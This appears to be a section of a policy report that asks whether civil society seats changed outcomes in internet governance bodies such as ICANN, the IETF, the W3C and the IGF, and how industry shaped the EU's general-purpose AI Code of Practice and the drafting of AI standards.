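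### Undeserved credit

A weak institution can use civil society members to look better than it is. In the experiment by Dellmuth and colleagues, people who read just one statement about hypothetical practices had more confidence in a real organisation. A press release about new civil society seats could have a similar effect even if the seats carried no rights.

Participation can also take the place of stronger checks. *ICANN Inc*, a paper on ICANN's accountability, argues that private corporations normally answer to members or shareholders, to competitors, and to courts or regulators. None of these controls applied to ICANN. It responded to complaints about its accountability by creating more opportunities for comment, review and participation, but people still had no way to make it do anything. An AI standards body without a government supervisor could respond to its critics in the same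 way.

Civil society's approval is valuable because people tend to believe it. *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2020) reports a survey experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from civil society organisations and national governments affected the perceived legitimacy of international organisations more than the international organisations' own messages did. A rights group's praise could therefore help an AI institute more than the institute's own publicity.

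The NIST AI Consortium's limits on what members can say about it seem unfair, because NIST can benefit from a campaign group's reputation while the group can't easily tell the public that its membership has achieved nothing. A right to publish dissents would make the arrangement fairer, because a group's silence would then be some evidence that it had no serious objections.

Civil society members may also have more leverage than their formal rights suggest. In Bernauer and Gampfer's experiment, ratings fell sharply when civil society lost its place. The researchers tested exclusion, not resignation, but a well-publicised resignation might do similar damage. A group could threaten to resign unless it received documents or a real answer to its proposals. The threat would work only if the public was paying attention and the group was prepared to give up its seat.

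## What did civil society change in internet governance?

Civil society groups have taken part in internet bodies since the late 1990s, long enough to compare what they asked for with what happened. In 2016 they helped write human rights into ICANN's rules. In 2019 ICANN removed a limit on the price of .org names, although nearly everyone who commented opposed this. A year later it blocked the sale of the organisation that runs .org, but outside campaigners and California's attorney general probably influenced that decision more than anyone holding a seat did.

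Some internet bodies make decisions and others only hold discussions. ICANN decides which top-level names exist and sets terms for the organisations that run them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) write voluntary technical standards that much of the industry follows. The Internet Governance Forum and the two NETmundial meetings in São Paulo have produced, at most, non-binding texts. A seat on a decision-making body is easier to assess because there is a decision to examine. A forum may influence a government years later without leaving any record, so its influence is easy to overstate or understate.

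### How ICANN seats civil society

ICANN is a Californian non-profit that contracts with registries, which each run a top-level name such as .org, and with registrars, which sell individual names to the public. Policy for names that don't belong to a country starts in the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO). The bylaws give non-commercial groups six seats on the GNSO's council, commercial groups six, registries three and registrars three (ICANN, 2018). A nominating committee chooses three more members, one of whom can't vote.

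The six non-commercial seats belong to the Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group (NCSG), which has members in more than 160 countries. Members elect the chair and vote directly for their representatives on the council. Organisations, academics and individual internet users can all join, so the group's positions aren't purely those of civil society.

A working group drafts recommendations for a new policy. The council then votes on them in two houses, one for registries and registrars and the other for commercial and non-commercial groups. A recommendation that wins a majority in both houses goes to ICANN's Board. Under ICANN's rules, if a supermajority of the council approved it, the Board must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the directors decide that it isn't in the best interests of ICANN or its community. If the council approved it by less than a supermajority, a simple majority of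 the Board can reject it.

The non-commercial members hold six of the 13 votes in their house. Commercial members hold another six, and a member from the nominating committee holds the last. If all six non-commercial members vote against a recommendation, it passes only if the other seven all support it. The commercial members have the same power to block recommendations.

Individual users have their own 15-member body, the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC). It can advise ICANN on any subject and chooses one of the Board's 16 voting directors, but it has no vote on the GNSO council.

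The council seats carry more power than any seat civil society holds on the AI bodies described earlier, but the council votes only on policy. ICANN also exercises a great deal of power through contracts, which its staff negotiate, and both disputes over .org were about a contract.

### The end of American oversight, 2014–2016

ICANN used to manage the master list of top-level names under a contract with the US Commerce Department. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up its role if the internet community produced an acceptable plan to replace it, but ruled out any plan that put governments in charge.

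Civil society seats didn't cause this decision. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of American surveillance, which made the US government's special role hard to defend abroad. Some governments already wanted an intergovernmental body to take over. In October 2013 the heads of ICANN and other technical organisations called for faster globalisation of ICANN's functions.

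The seats did give civil society a part in writing the terms of the American withdrawal. Milton Mueller represented non-commercial users in the 30-person coordinating group that assembled the plan. Non-commercial participants and ALAC members also worked alongside companies, engineers and governments in another group, which drafted new ways to hold ICANN to account after the withdrawal. The American contract ended on 1 October 2016.

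The new rules gave an "Empowered Community" of five groups, including the GNSO and ALAC, the power to reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its bylaws and remove its directors. The *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* also provide for a new entity to carry out the technical work and a customer committee to monitor it. ICANN also adopted a commitment to respect human rights and a limit on its ability to regulate what people publish online, both of which non-commercial participants had pressed for. The human rights commitment applies only within ICANN's mission and goes no further than existing law.

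The drafters first wanted the community to become a legal member of ICANN, which would have given it extensive powers under California law. After the Board objected, they settled for a weaker arrangement based on the right to appoint and remove directors.

Even then, the participants disagreed about who should use the new powers. A GNSO drafting team's report (2016) records that representatives of business users, internet providers and intellectual property owners all opposed letting the GNSO council exercise these powers through its existing voting structure, in which non-commercial groups have as many seats as commercial ones. The team recommended letting any stakeholder group request an inspection of ICANN's documents. A similar right would be valuable to civil society members of an AI testing institute, because the institute could otherwise decide what they see.

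The handover would almost certainly have gone ahead without civil society seats. ICANN would probably also have accepted some new controls, because companies and American politicians wanted them. The human rights commitment is the result most likely to have depended on those seats. Few other participants had a strong reason to insist on it, and it might well have disappeared from the plan without people in the drafting group to defend it.

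### The price of a .org name

Until 2019, ICANN's contract with the .org registry limited price increases to 10 per cent a year. ICANN's *Proposed Renewal of .org Registry Agreement* (2019) asked for public comments on a new contract with no limit. Staff wanted the .org contract to match the standard one for more than 1,200 newer top-level domains. ICANN had retreated from a similar proposal in 2006 after a public outcry.

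The Public Interest Registry (PIR), a non-profit, runs .org, and charities and community groups are among its main customers. Several large American non-profits, including the YMCA and National Public Radio, told ICANN that they had trusted it to keep prices stable (CircleID, 2019). ICANN received more than 3,300 comments, and 98.1 per cent of them opposed the new terms, according to a domain investors' association (CircleID, 2020). The association had supplied an online template that generated many of the comments. ICANN's ombudsman called many of the comments "more akin to spam" (Murphy, 2019). Still, hardly anyone outside ICANN and the registries seems to have written in favour.

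The groups with seats at ICANN were less hostile than the public to removing the .org price cap. NCSG's *Proposed Renewal of .org Registry Agreement* opposed the removal but was willing to accept a higher cap, with a review midway through the contract. The NCSG also disclosed that PIR supported the group, which made its objection to PIR's price rises awkward.

ALAC couldn't agree on a position. According to ALAC (2019), some members wanted to keep the caps because organisations can't easily leave an address they have used for years. Others thought higher prices would encourage competition and deter fraudsters, who buy names in bulk. A third view was that ICANN should keep the caps for a limited time. ALAC also had ties to the seller. Income from .org went to PIR's parent, the Internet Society, and many of ALAC's member organisations were Internet Society chapters.

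None of these groups got a vote. ICANN's staff treated the change as an ordinary contract renewal and briefed the Board at two closed meetings, which had no minutes, according to Domain Incite. The new contract was in place on 30 June 2019. If ICANN had treated the change as a policy, the six non-commercial council members could have blocked it with one more vote from their house.

The registrar Namecheap challenged the decision through ICANN's independent review process. The *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* (International Centre for Dispute Resolution, 2022) shows in unusual detail how an institution can consult people without answering them. Staff knew the caps were a "hot topic", and one employee suggested describing the change more simply because a careful explanation would make it "stand out". The staff's report on the comments summarised the objections but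 didn't explain why ICANN had rejected them. ICANN then claimed legal privilege over almost all its internal documents about the decision.

The panel concluded that ICANN had broken its own transparency rules and that the Board should have made the decision. The Board had formally approved earlier renewals for the older names, and ICANN's staff seem to have expected it to vote on this one. But the panel rejected Namecheap's claim of discrimination and could only recommend a remedy.

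ICANN followed one recommendation by hiring an economist, Gregory Leonard, to study whether .org and .info had enough market power to justify price controls. Leonard found that neither had "substantial and durable market power", according to ICANN's briefing papers (2024), which proposed leaving prices for both uncapped. The Board adopted that resolution on 10 November 2024, BTW Media reports. In 2025, a Californian court refused to force ICANN into new price talks (Murphy, 2025, *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps*). Namecheap then gave up a second review case (Murphy, 2026, *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps*).

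The critics won the argument about procedure but didn't get the price caps back. It isn't clear that losing them has cost charities much. PIR's first increase since 2016 took the wholesale price from $9.93 to $11 on 1 June 2026 (Domain Name Wire, 2026). That is a rise of about 11 per cent over a decade, while the old contract would have allowed 10 per cent every year. The commercial registry for .info raised its price from $10.84 in 2019 to $19, but six annual rises of 10 per cent would have produced almost the same figure.

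Competition may have kept prices down, as Leonard argued. Namecheap suspected that the registries were waiting for the litigation to end. Public attention may also have restrained PIR, which had promised in *An Open Letter to the .ORG Community* not to raise prices unreasonably. If so, the campaign achieved some of its purpose despite losing the decision.

### The sale of the .org registry

In November 2019, less than five months after the caps ended, the Internet Society agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for more than $1.1 billion. PIR would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt. Under PIR's contract, the sale needed ICANN's approval, which ICANN couldn't unreasonably withhold. Clarivate, which owned a registrar, said ICANN routinely approves such changes of control.

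This time ICANN refused. Its *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) set out the Board's reasons in detail, so readers can compare the contribution of ICANN's own structure with that of outsiders.

Civil society's formal seats contributed little. The GNSO council had no vote on the sale, because this was again a matter of contract. ICANN's community could speak at a public forum in March 2020, and the Board received more than 30 letters. Even the directors with links to civil society didn't act together. Sarah Deutsch abstained, presumably because she also sat on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that opposed the sale, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN’s .org decision was NOT unanimous, and it was made in secret*. Avri Doria, who had long been active in ICANN's non-commercial groups, voted against blocking the sale and thought approving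 it would serve the public interest better.

The outside campaign was much larger. Nearly 900 organisations signed a letter against the sale, SiliconANGLE reported, and protesters delivered a petition at ICANN's office in Los Angeles. In response, PIR and Ethos offered in February 2020 to limit price increases and create a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to PIR's policies on censorship and users' data.

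The Board wasn't satisfied with the council, even though the council would have had a veto, which is about the strongest power a seat can carry. PIR's board would have had to approve the council's members, so the Board feared that the members could become "captured by or beholden to" the new owners. Public-interest seats on the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have the same problem if its founding companies could choose who filled them.

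California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had legal authority over ICANN because it is a Californian charity. In January his office sent ICANN 35 questions, some about the price caps. On 15 April, shortly before the Board was due to decide, Becerra urged it to reject the sale and promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect non-profits. The Board postponed its decision and rejected the sale on 30 April.

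The Board said that Becerra's letter was one reason among several and didn't determine the result. It had other good reasons to refuse, since the debt could have weakened PIR, Ethos had never run a registry, and some investors' identities were unclear. But the Board also had an interest in presenting the decision as its own, both to protect ICANN's independence and to show that it had reasonable grounds under the contract.

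The timing suggests that the letter was decisive. CircleID's *The .ORG Acquisition Delayed Following California’s Attorney General Letter to ICANN* (2020) relayed a report that the letter arrived hours before the Board's meeting and upset its plans. Domain Name Wire also thought the sale had been heading for approval until Becerra stepped in. Nobody has published a draft showing how the Board would otherwise have voted, so the letter's decisive role remains an inference.

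The campaign still mattered because it helped bring in the attorney general. Domain Incite gave most of the credit for stopping the sale to the EFF, working through Becerra's office. In his letter, Becerra cited the widespread opposition and the lack of support from anyone outside the deal. Most likely, campaigners turned an obscure contract into a public issue, a state official with legal powers took it up, and the Board then used its right to refuse. The result would probably have been the same if the NCSG had never had a seat at ICANN, but it might well have been different if ICANN had been based in a place where no public official supervised charities.

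### Two standards bodies

The IETF writes many of the standards that computers use to exchange data. It has no formal members, and so no civil society seats, but anyone can join its mailing lists and meetings as an individual. The chair of a group judges, without a vote, whether it has reached "rough consensus", meaning that the group has properly considered the objections even if some people still disagree.

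After Snowden's disclosures, participants at the IETF's November 2013 meeting strongly supported making mass surveillance harder. This led to RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig, published in May 2014. It treats widespread monitoring as a technical attack, whoever carries it out, and says engineers should reduce it where they can when they design new standards. Engineers have to be able to explain how they took monitoring into account, but they don't have to require encryption everywhere.

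The principle had practical effects. In 2018 the IETF completed a new version of TLS, the standard that encrypts most web traffic. It left out an older method that some financial companies had wanted to keep because it made traffic inside their own networks easier to inspect.

Civil society had some influence here. Alissa Cooper, then at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, co-wrote the IETF's 2013 privacy guidance, which RFC 7258 builds on. But Snowden and the journalists who published the documents did far more to put surveillance on the agenda. Many engineers were angry, and large internet companies had their own reasons to want encryption after learning that intelligence agencies had tapped their private links. The IETF would probably have adopted something similar without civil society participants, though perhaps with less preparation.

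At the W3C, civil society had more formal rights but got a worse result. The dispute was over Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard that lets web browsers play copy-protected video from services such as Netflix. American law restricts breaking copy protection, sometimes even for legitimate purposes. The EFF feared that security researchers could be sued for exposing flaws in the software, and that the law could stop people from adapting video for disabled viewers.

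The EFF joined the W3C in 2013 and used almost every right it had as a member. It filed formal objections and proposed a compromise in which companies would get their standard if they promised not to sue people doing this kind of work. The W3C didn't make that promise a condition. Its director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved the standard in July 2017. The EFF appealed, which forced a vote of the members for the first time in the W3C's history. The members backed the standard by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. The W3C published it in September, and the EFF resigned the same day.

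The W3C would have approved the standard without the EFF, and probably sooner. The major browsers already supported the technology, so a refusal would not have removed copy protection from the web. The EFF did obtain a vote that showed how divided the members were, and its resignation drew attention to the issue, but neither made researchers safer from lawsuits.

The two results depended more on what companies wanted than on anyone's participation rights. Encryption suited the large internet companies, while the EFF's proposal would have taken a legal tool away from film studios and streaming services. If civil society members of an AI standards body insisted on a costly test, AI companies could likewise ignore the body unless a law or a major customer required them to follow its standards.

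### The forums

The UN held its World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments negotiated the official texts. Civil society groups could attend and speak at certain points, but they were so dissatisfied in Geneva that they issued their own declaration.

Civil society groups had a better position between the Geneva and Tunis meetings of the World Summit on the Information Society. The UN Secretary-General appointed a working group of 40 people from governments, business and civil society, who took part as equals. The group wrote a definition of internet governance that included civil society and proposed a new forum for discussion. Governments accepted both in Tunis.

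Civil society members of the working group probably influenced the definition, and their successors could later cite it as an official text when governments tried to exclude them. It is harder to credit the working group's civil society members with the forum, because governments couldn't agree on whether to end American oversight of ICANN, and a forum without powers was a compromise both sides could accept.

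The Internet Governance Forum first met in 2006. Its founding text gives it no oversight function and makes its work non-binding. Civil society members sit with governments, companies and technical experts on the advisory group that plans the annual meeting. They therefore have a real say over the agenda, but the meeting makes no decisions.

The most persistent complaint about the Forum is that it produces few results. In 2012 a UN working group recommended more tangible outputs, and the Forum has since expanded its work between meetings, including papers on good practice. No government or company has to act on these papers. Defenders reply that people speak more freely when they aren't negotiating, and that contacts made at the Forum lead to agreements elsewhere. This may be true but is very difficult to check. If civil society lost its seats on the advisory group, the Forum's programme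 would change, but there is little evidence that any law or technical standard would.

NETmundial was meant to achieve more with the same mix of participants. Brazil hosted the first meeting in April 2014, in response to Snowden's disclosures. Civil society had places on the organising committees, and participants from each sector took turns speaking. The two-day meeting produced a statement of principles that included human rights and condemned arbitrary mass surveillance in general terms.

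The need for broad agreement also weakened the statement. Civil society groups wanted it to endorse net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, but the final text left it for later discussion. Many of these groups publicly expressed disappointment at the end. The statement was not binding, but its language on rights would probably have been even weaker without their seats.

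Brazilian campaigners got much more from lobbying their own legislature than civil society got from its seats at the meeting, which produced only a promise to keep discussing net neutrality. As it opened, President Dilma Rousseff signed the Marco Civil, a binding law on internet rights that protects net neutrality. Brazilian civil society had spent years helping to shape the law and pressing Congress to pass it.

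The second meeting, NETmundial+10, took place in April 2024 and dealt mainly with how to run such processes well. Under its São Paulo guidelines, organisers should take account of differences in power between participants. Having seats probably helped civil society get that point included, but it will only change anything if organisers choose to follow it.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed its 20-year review of the World Summit and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. Governments had previously renewed it for limited periods, most recently for ten years in 2015. Civil society groups had lobbied for permanence and taken part in consultations, but so had companies and technical organisations, and many governments already agreed. Governments alone made the decision. The Forum no longer needs periodic renewal, but it still cannot require anyone to act on what its participants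 say.

### The cases compared

| Case | Right civil society held | Outcome | Likely cause | Different without that right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of American oversight, 2014–2016 | Places in the drafting groups; votes through the GNSO | Handover, new community powers and a human rights commitment | American decision after Snowden; the drafting groups shaped the terms | Handover: no. Human rights commitment: probably |
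| .org price caps, 2019 | Comment only, because staff treated the change as a contract matter | ICANN removed the caps | Staff wanted a standard contract | No |
| Sale of the .org registry, 2020 | Letters and a public forum; no council vote | ICANN blocked the sale | Attorney general's intervention, encouraged by an outside campaign | Probably not |
| IETF and mass surveillance, 2014 | Open participation as individuals | New design principle against monitoring | Snowden, engineers' anger and companies' interests | Probably not |
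| W3C and copy protection, 2017 | Full membership, with objection, appeal and vote | W3C approved the standard | Browsers already supported it | No, except for less delay |
| World Summit, 2003–2005 | Limited speaking rights; equal places in a working group | New forum and a definition that includes civil society | Deadlock between governments; the working group's draft | Definition: probably. Forum: unclear |
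| Internet Governance Forum, since 2006 | Places on the group that plans meetings | Annual discussions with few traceable results | No power to decide | Programme: yes. Laws and standards: no clear evidence |
| NETmundial, 2014 | Places on committees and equal turns to speak | Non-binding principles without net neutrality | Need for broad agreement | Probably weaker language on rights |
| NETmundial+10, 2024 | Places in the organising and drafting process | Voluntary guidelines on participation | Shared interest in better procedures | Probably less attention to unequal power |
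| World Summit review, 2025 | Consultation | Permanent Internet Governance Forum | Wide support among governments and other groups | Probably not |

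## Can industry dominate a body that is open to everyone?

Companies can gain disproportionate influence over an open process without keeping anybody out. The best-documented case in AI is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which 13 appointed experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025 with comments from about 1,000 participants. AI developers were a small minority of those participants, but they had their own workshops with the drafters and could refuse to sign the result. By March 2025 the draft had shifted a long way towards the developers' positions. The final text reversed part of that shift, after protests from civil society and from politicians who had negotiated the AI Act.

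### How capture works when nobody is excluded

An industry can capture a body through ordinary procedure, while everyone follows the rules. The more familiar forms of capture are bribery and officials going easy on an industry in the hope of a job there.

The simplest way for industry to dominate an open body is through private contact before or alongside the public process. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, examined 90 American rules on toxic air pollution. Before the EPA published its proposals, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Anyone could comment on the proposals afterwards, but by then the EPA had chosen their basic structure.

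Companies also control much of the technical information. If a developer tells officials that a proposed test would take six months, a rival developer may be the only one who knows it would take two weeks, and the rival has no reason to say so. An agency with its own engineers is harder to mislead. Companies can also submit so much material that only other companies have time to read it, which Wagner calls "information capture".

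Deadlines favour organisations with the most staff. Participants had 19 days to comment on the third draft of the Code, whether they were a company with a large policy team or a charity whose only employee might well have had another consultation closing the same week.

With a voluntary code, companies can also threaten not to sign. A code that no major developer adopts is a failure for the officials who commissioned it, so they have a strong reason to find out what the developers will accept. A company whose signature they need nearly has a veto, even though it has no vote. Civil society groups can't make an equivalent threat, because the code works just as well without their signatures.

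Companies sometimes win an argument because they are right, so a change in their favour doesn't prove capture. There is more reason to suspect capture when the change follows private contact, conflicts with the purpose of the law and has no convincing public explanation.

### How the EU drafted its Code

The AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the Code describes one way to meet them until technical standards are ready. Andrews writes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to developers of general-purpose models broadly. The chapter on safety and security covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. Its chairs assumed that it would apply to between five and 15 companies,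 according to their statement introducing the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The 13 chairs and vice-chairs ran four working groups. The AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They received 427 responses to an opening consultation, 354 to a survey on the first draft and 336 to one on the second. The AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

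*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, examined how this worked in practice. It found that developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list.

The other 350 or so organisations attended working groups and crowded plenary meetings. They had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool where the audience votes on which questions it wants answered, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During meetings they couldn't unmute themselves or type comments, only react with emojis. They never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. A representative of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but didn't receive one, so she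 wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up later. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said officials told the groups that only minor changes were possible by then.

The Commission rejected this account. Its spokesman said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Euronews). That is hard to believe, because the chairs listed "provider workshops" among the key features of the process and mentioned no equivalent for anyone else.

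Google complained of the opposite, that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. The campaigners' figures imply about 30 developers among nearly 400 organisations, so Google was right about the numbers. But the chairs weren't counting votes, so being outnumbered did the developers little harm.

Corporate Europe Observatory exists to oppose corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous interviews, but other participants support some of its account. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, written for a Brussels think tank, Torchio and Goodger (2025) thought the Commission had mostly managed the process skilfully, but reported that experts in the working groups had noticed a distinct loss of transparency from around the third draft. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that a few American companies had private meetings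 and exclusive access to the latest text in the closing months. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, a non-profit that campaigned for a stronger Code. The consumer organisation BEUC, however, welcomed the chairs' openness and constructive approach in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

The Commission had also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to help run the process. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and Microsoft gave it a partner award while Wavestone was working on the Code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services. CEPS counted Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year. According to the campaigners' sources, the consultants reviewed or summarised written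 comments, which can determine which arguments a busy chair reads.

The two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that the Commission should have rejected the consultancies because of their commercial interests. It isn't clear what came of the complaint. Nobody has shown that the consultants distorted a summary, and a professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The Ombudsman has since opened an inquiry into a similar dispute over the Commission's AI envoy. Transparency International EU objected to the envoy's board positions and AI shares in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*.

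### From the third draft to the final text

The sharpest dispute was over which risks developers must assess. The second draft required them to assess large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft sent EU governments papers arguing, in identical words, that this should be optional, and the third draft made it optional. That draft also put risks to other fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on the same list of risks "for potential consideration".

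The chairs had their own reasons, even though the sequence looks like capture. They wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. They also thought that harm to rights arises more clearly in finished products than in the underlying models, and they read the Act as covering only risks that come from unusually powerful capabilities. This last argument is a serious one, because a small, old model can discriminate too. However, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology's European office, points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions fundamental rights.

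Later that month, 16 organisations and individuals wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included ARTICLE 19, ECNL, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights. Their letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, argued that an optional list would let companies choose their own risks, and that independent assessors would then examine only those. The signatories also checked the industry frameworks the chairs had relied on, and found that all but one failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child abuse material. They asked for these risks to go back on the main list.

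| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fundamental rights** | On the optional list | Developers must consider them when identifying systemic risks |
| **Child sexual abuse material** | On the optional list | Developers must analyse whether the risk is systemic |
| **Independent evaluation** | Weaker than in earlier drafts | Required for new models with systemic risk, unless they are similarly safe to one that already complies |
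| **Whistleblowers** | Specific protections | Specific protections removed |

The signatories got much of what they had asked for. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, the final text requires developers to consider broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, when they draw up their lists. But developers must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Torchio and Goodger's conclusion that the final version no longer ranks systemic risks is therefore a little generous. A developer can still decide that its model's effect on rights isn't a systemic risk, but it now has to analyse that effect first, document the analysis and publish a summary.

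The letter probably helped, but politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, including the European Parliament's lead negotiators, had also just written to Virkkunen expressing "great concern" about the draft. They could question the Commission in Parliament and had some authority on what the Act meant. Civil society's letter cited theirs twice. The versions written between March and July never became public, so nobody can trace the change to a particular argument. The campaigners most likely supplied detailed reasons that the politicians' support made harder to ignore.

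The signatories also probably didn't need their places in the process to achieve this, because the third draft was public and an outside group could have written the same letter. But participation gave them practice with earlier drafts and contact with the chairs, which may have made their arguments more precise.

Companies also won concessions in those final months. The Code lost its specific protections for whistleblowers, and the final version lets developers wait until they release a model before giving regulators their full report on its risks. The chairs publicly regretted the gap in whistleblower protection and asked the AI Office to set up a confidential reporting channel. The human rights group WITNESS took part in the drafting. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it called the final version more balanced than the earlier ones but still thought the Commission had put companies'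 interests ahead of civil society's requests on fundamental rights.

### Industry's objections

Many companies thought the Code demanded too much. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, while Google and Microsoft said its requirements went beyond the AI Act. Another lobbying paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and complained that members of civil society led the working groups. The chairs were mostly academics and other independent experts, so the paper used "civil society" very broadly. The American government also wrote to the Commission to object.

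A day after the Code's publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI were all still deciding whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Google and OpenAI signed within weeks, but Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Torchio and Goodger reported that some experts outside the industry shared the objection about scope and thought the Code stretched the Act's principles. The claim that the safety chapter would crush small businesses is harder to defend, because its drafters expected it to cover 15 companies at most. The copyright rules reach many more developers, and one non-profit participant said companies' resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

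Meta's refusal wasn't only about the text either. Nemitz and Oueslati noted that the company had announced in February 2025, months before the final version, that it wouldn't sign. They thought some American companies were using their signatures to show support for their own government. A concession on the wording wouldn't have won over a company that had political reasons to refuse.

Companies do have a good case for taking part in the drafting. They know how they train their models, which tests are practical and how long it takes to fix a fault. Drafters who ignored them could easily write a rule that companies can't follow, or one they can satisfy without making anything safer. This justifies hearing companies' evidence, but not letting them see the latest text before anyone else. A developer can explain at a meeting with other experts, or in a paper they can check, why a test won't work.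 Trade secrets and security flaws are an exception, but deciding whether discrimination belongs on a list of risks involves neither.

### The committee that writes the standards

The Code is a temporary measure for general-purpose models. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, the private standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing the technical standards. Their joint committee on AI is called JTC 21.

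Outsiders can't find out exactly who writes the standards. The committee's internal platform lists the national standards body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent, and working documents are confidential. The European Commission argued that publishing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards.

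The membership figures conflict. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory estimated that more than half of the committee's roughly 140 members came from companies and consultancies. The European Commission, citing a questionnaire the committee ran two months later, said that more than half came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were "independents". Both could be true if experts joined in the meantime or if many company staff ignored the questionnaire. The Commission's total also combines four groups, so it doesn't show how many members speak for consumers or workers. A self-employed "independent" might also earn a living by advising AI companies.

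Civil society takes an active part in this committee, but national standards bodies hold the formal votes. EU law recognises organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses in standard-setting, and all four follow the committee's work. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on making the process more inclusive. The small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk management standards, but it isn't civil society in the usual sense because it represents businesses. The environmental organisation mostly monitors the work.

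Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this system too, and asked for rules on balance, openness and conflicts of interest like those for the Commission's own expert groups. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in the letter that opened the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the committee would have to make discretionary choices about rights as well as technical choices. The Commission replied that strict conflict-of-interest rules would shut out every AI developer and deprive the committee of expertise it badly needed.

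Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the committee and reviews each standard before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to press for more transparency and made several suggestions. The outcome gave campaigners no right to see who is drafting the standards.

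The Commission's review is a real check on industry. Officials examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, would satisfy the Act's quality management requirement, and rejected it because it used a fundamentally different idea of risk. Officials with legal authority can therefore block an unsuitable standard even if companies like it. They are less able to notice what nobody on the committee thought to include, and a well-prepared consumer member could help most by pointing out such omissions.

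### The Partnership on AI

Unlike the EU, which can make rules, the Partnership on AI is a non-profit that has to rely on persuasion. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 to develop good practice with researchers and civil society. Company and non-company members had equal numbers of seats on its board, and non-profits soon outnumbered companies among its members.

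Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said that the Partnership had not changed the attitudes of its member companies or led them to consult civil society systematically, and that civil society's role was shrinking. Access Now also wanted a ban on uses of facial recognition that enable mass surveillance, which the Partnership wasn't willing to support. An organisation that needs companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to stay will struggle to call for a ban on something they sell.

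One member's resignation letter isn't enough to judge the whole Partnership fairly. In 2019 the Partnership published a critical report on software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, although the Partnership's founders had little money at stake in that market. After Access Now left, the Partnership launched a public database of AI incidents and, in 2023, issued guidance on synthetic media, such as realistic fake videos. OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC were among the first to support the guidance. WITNESS also supported it, so at least one human rights group thought staying involved was worthwhile.

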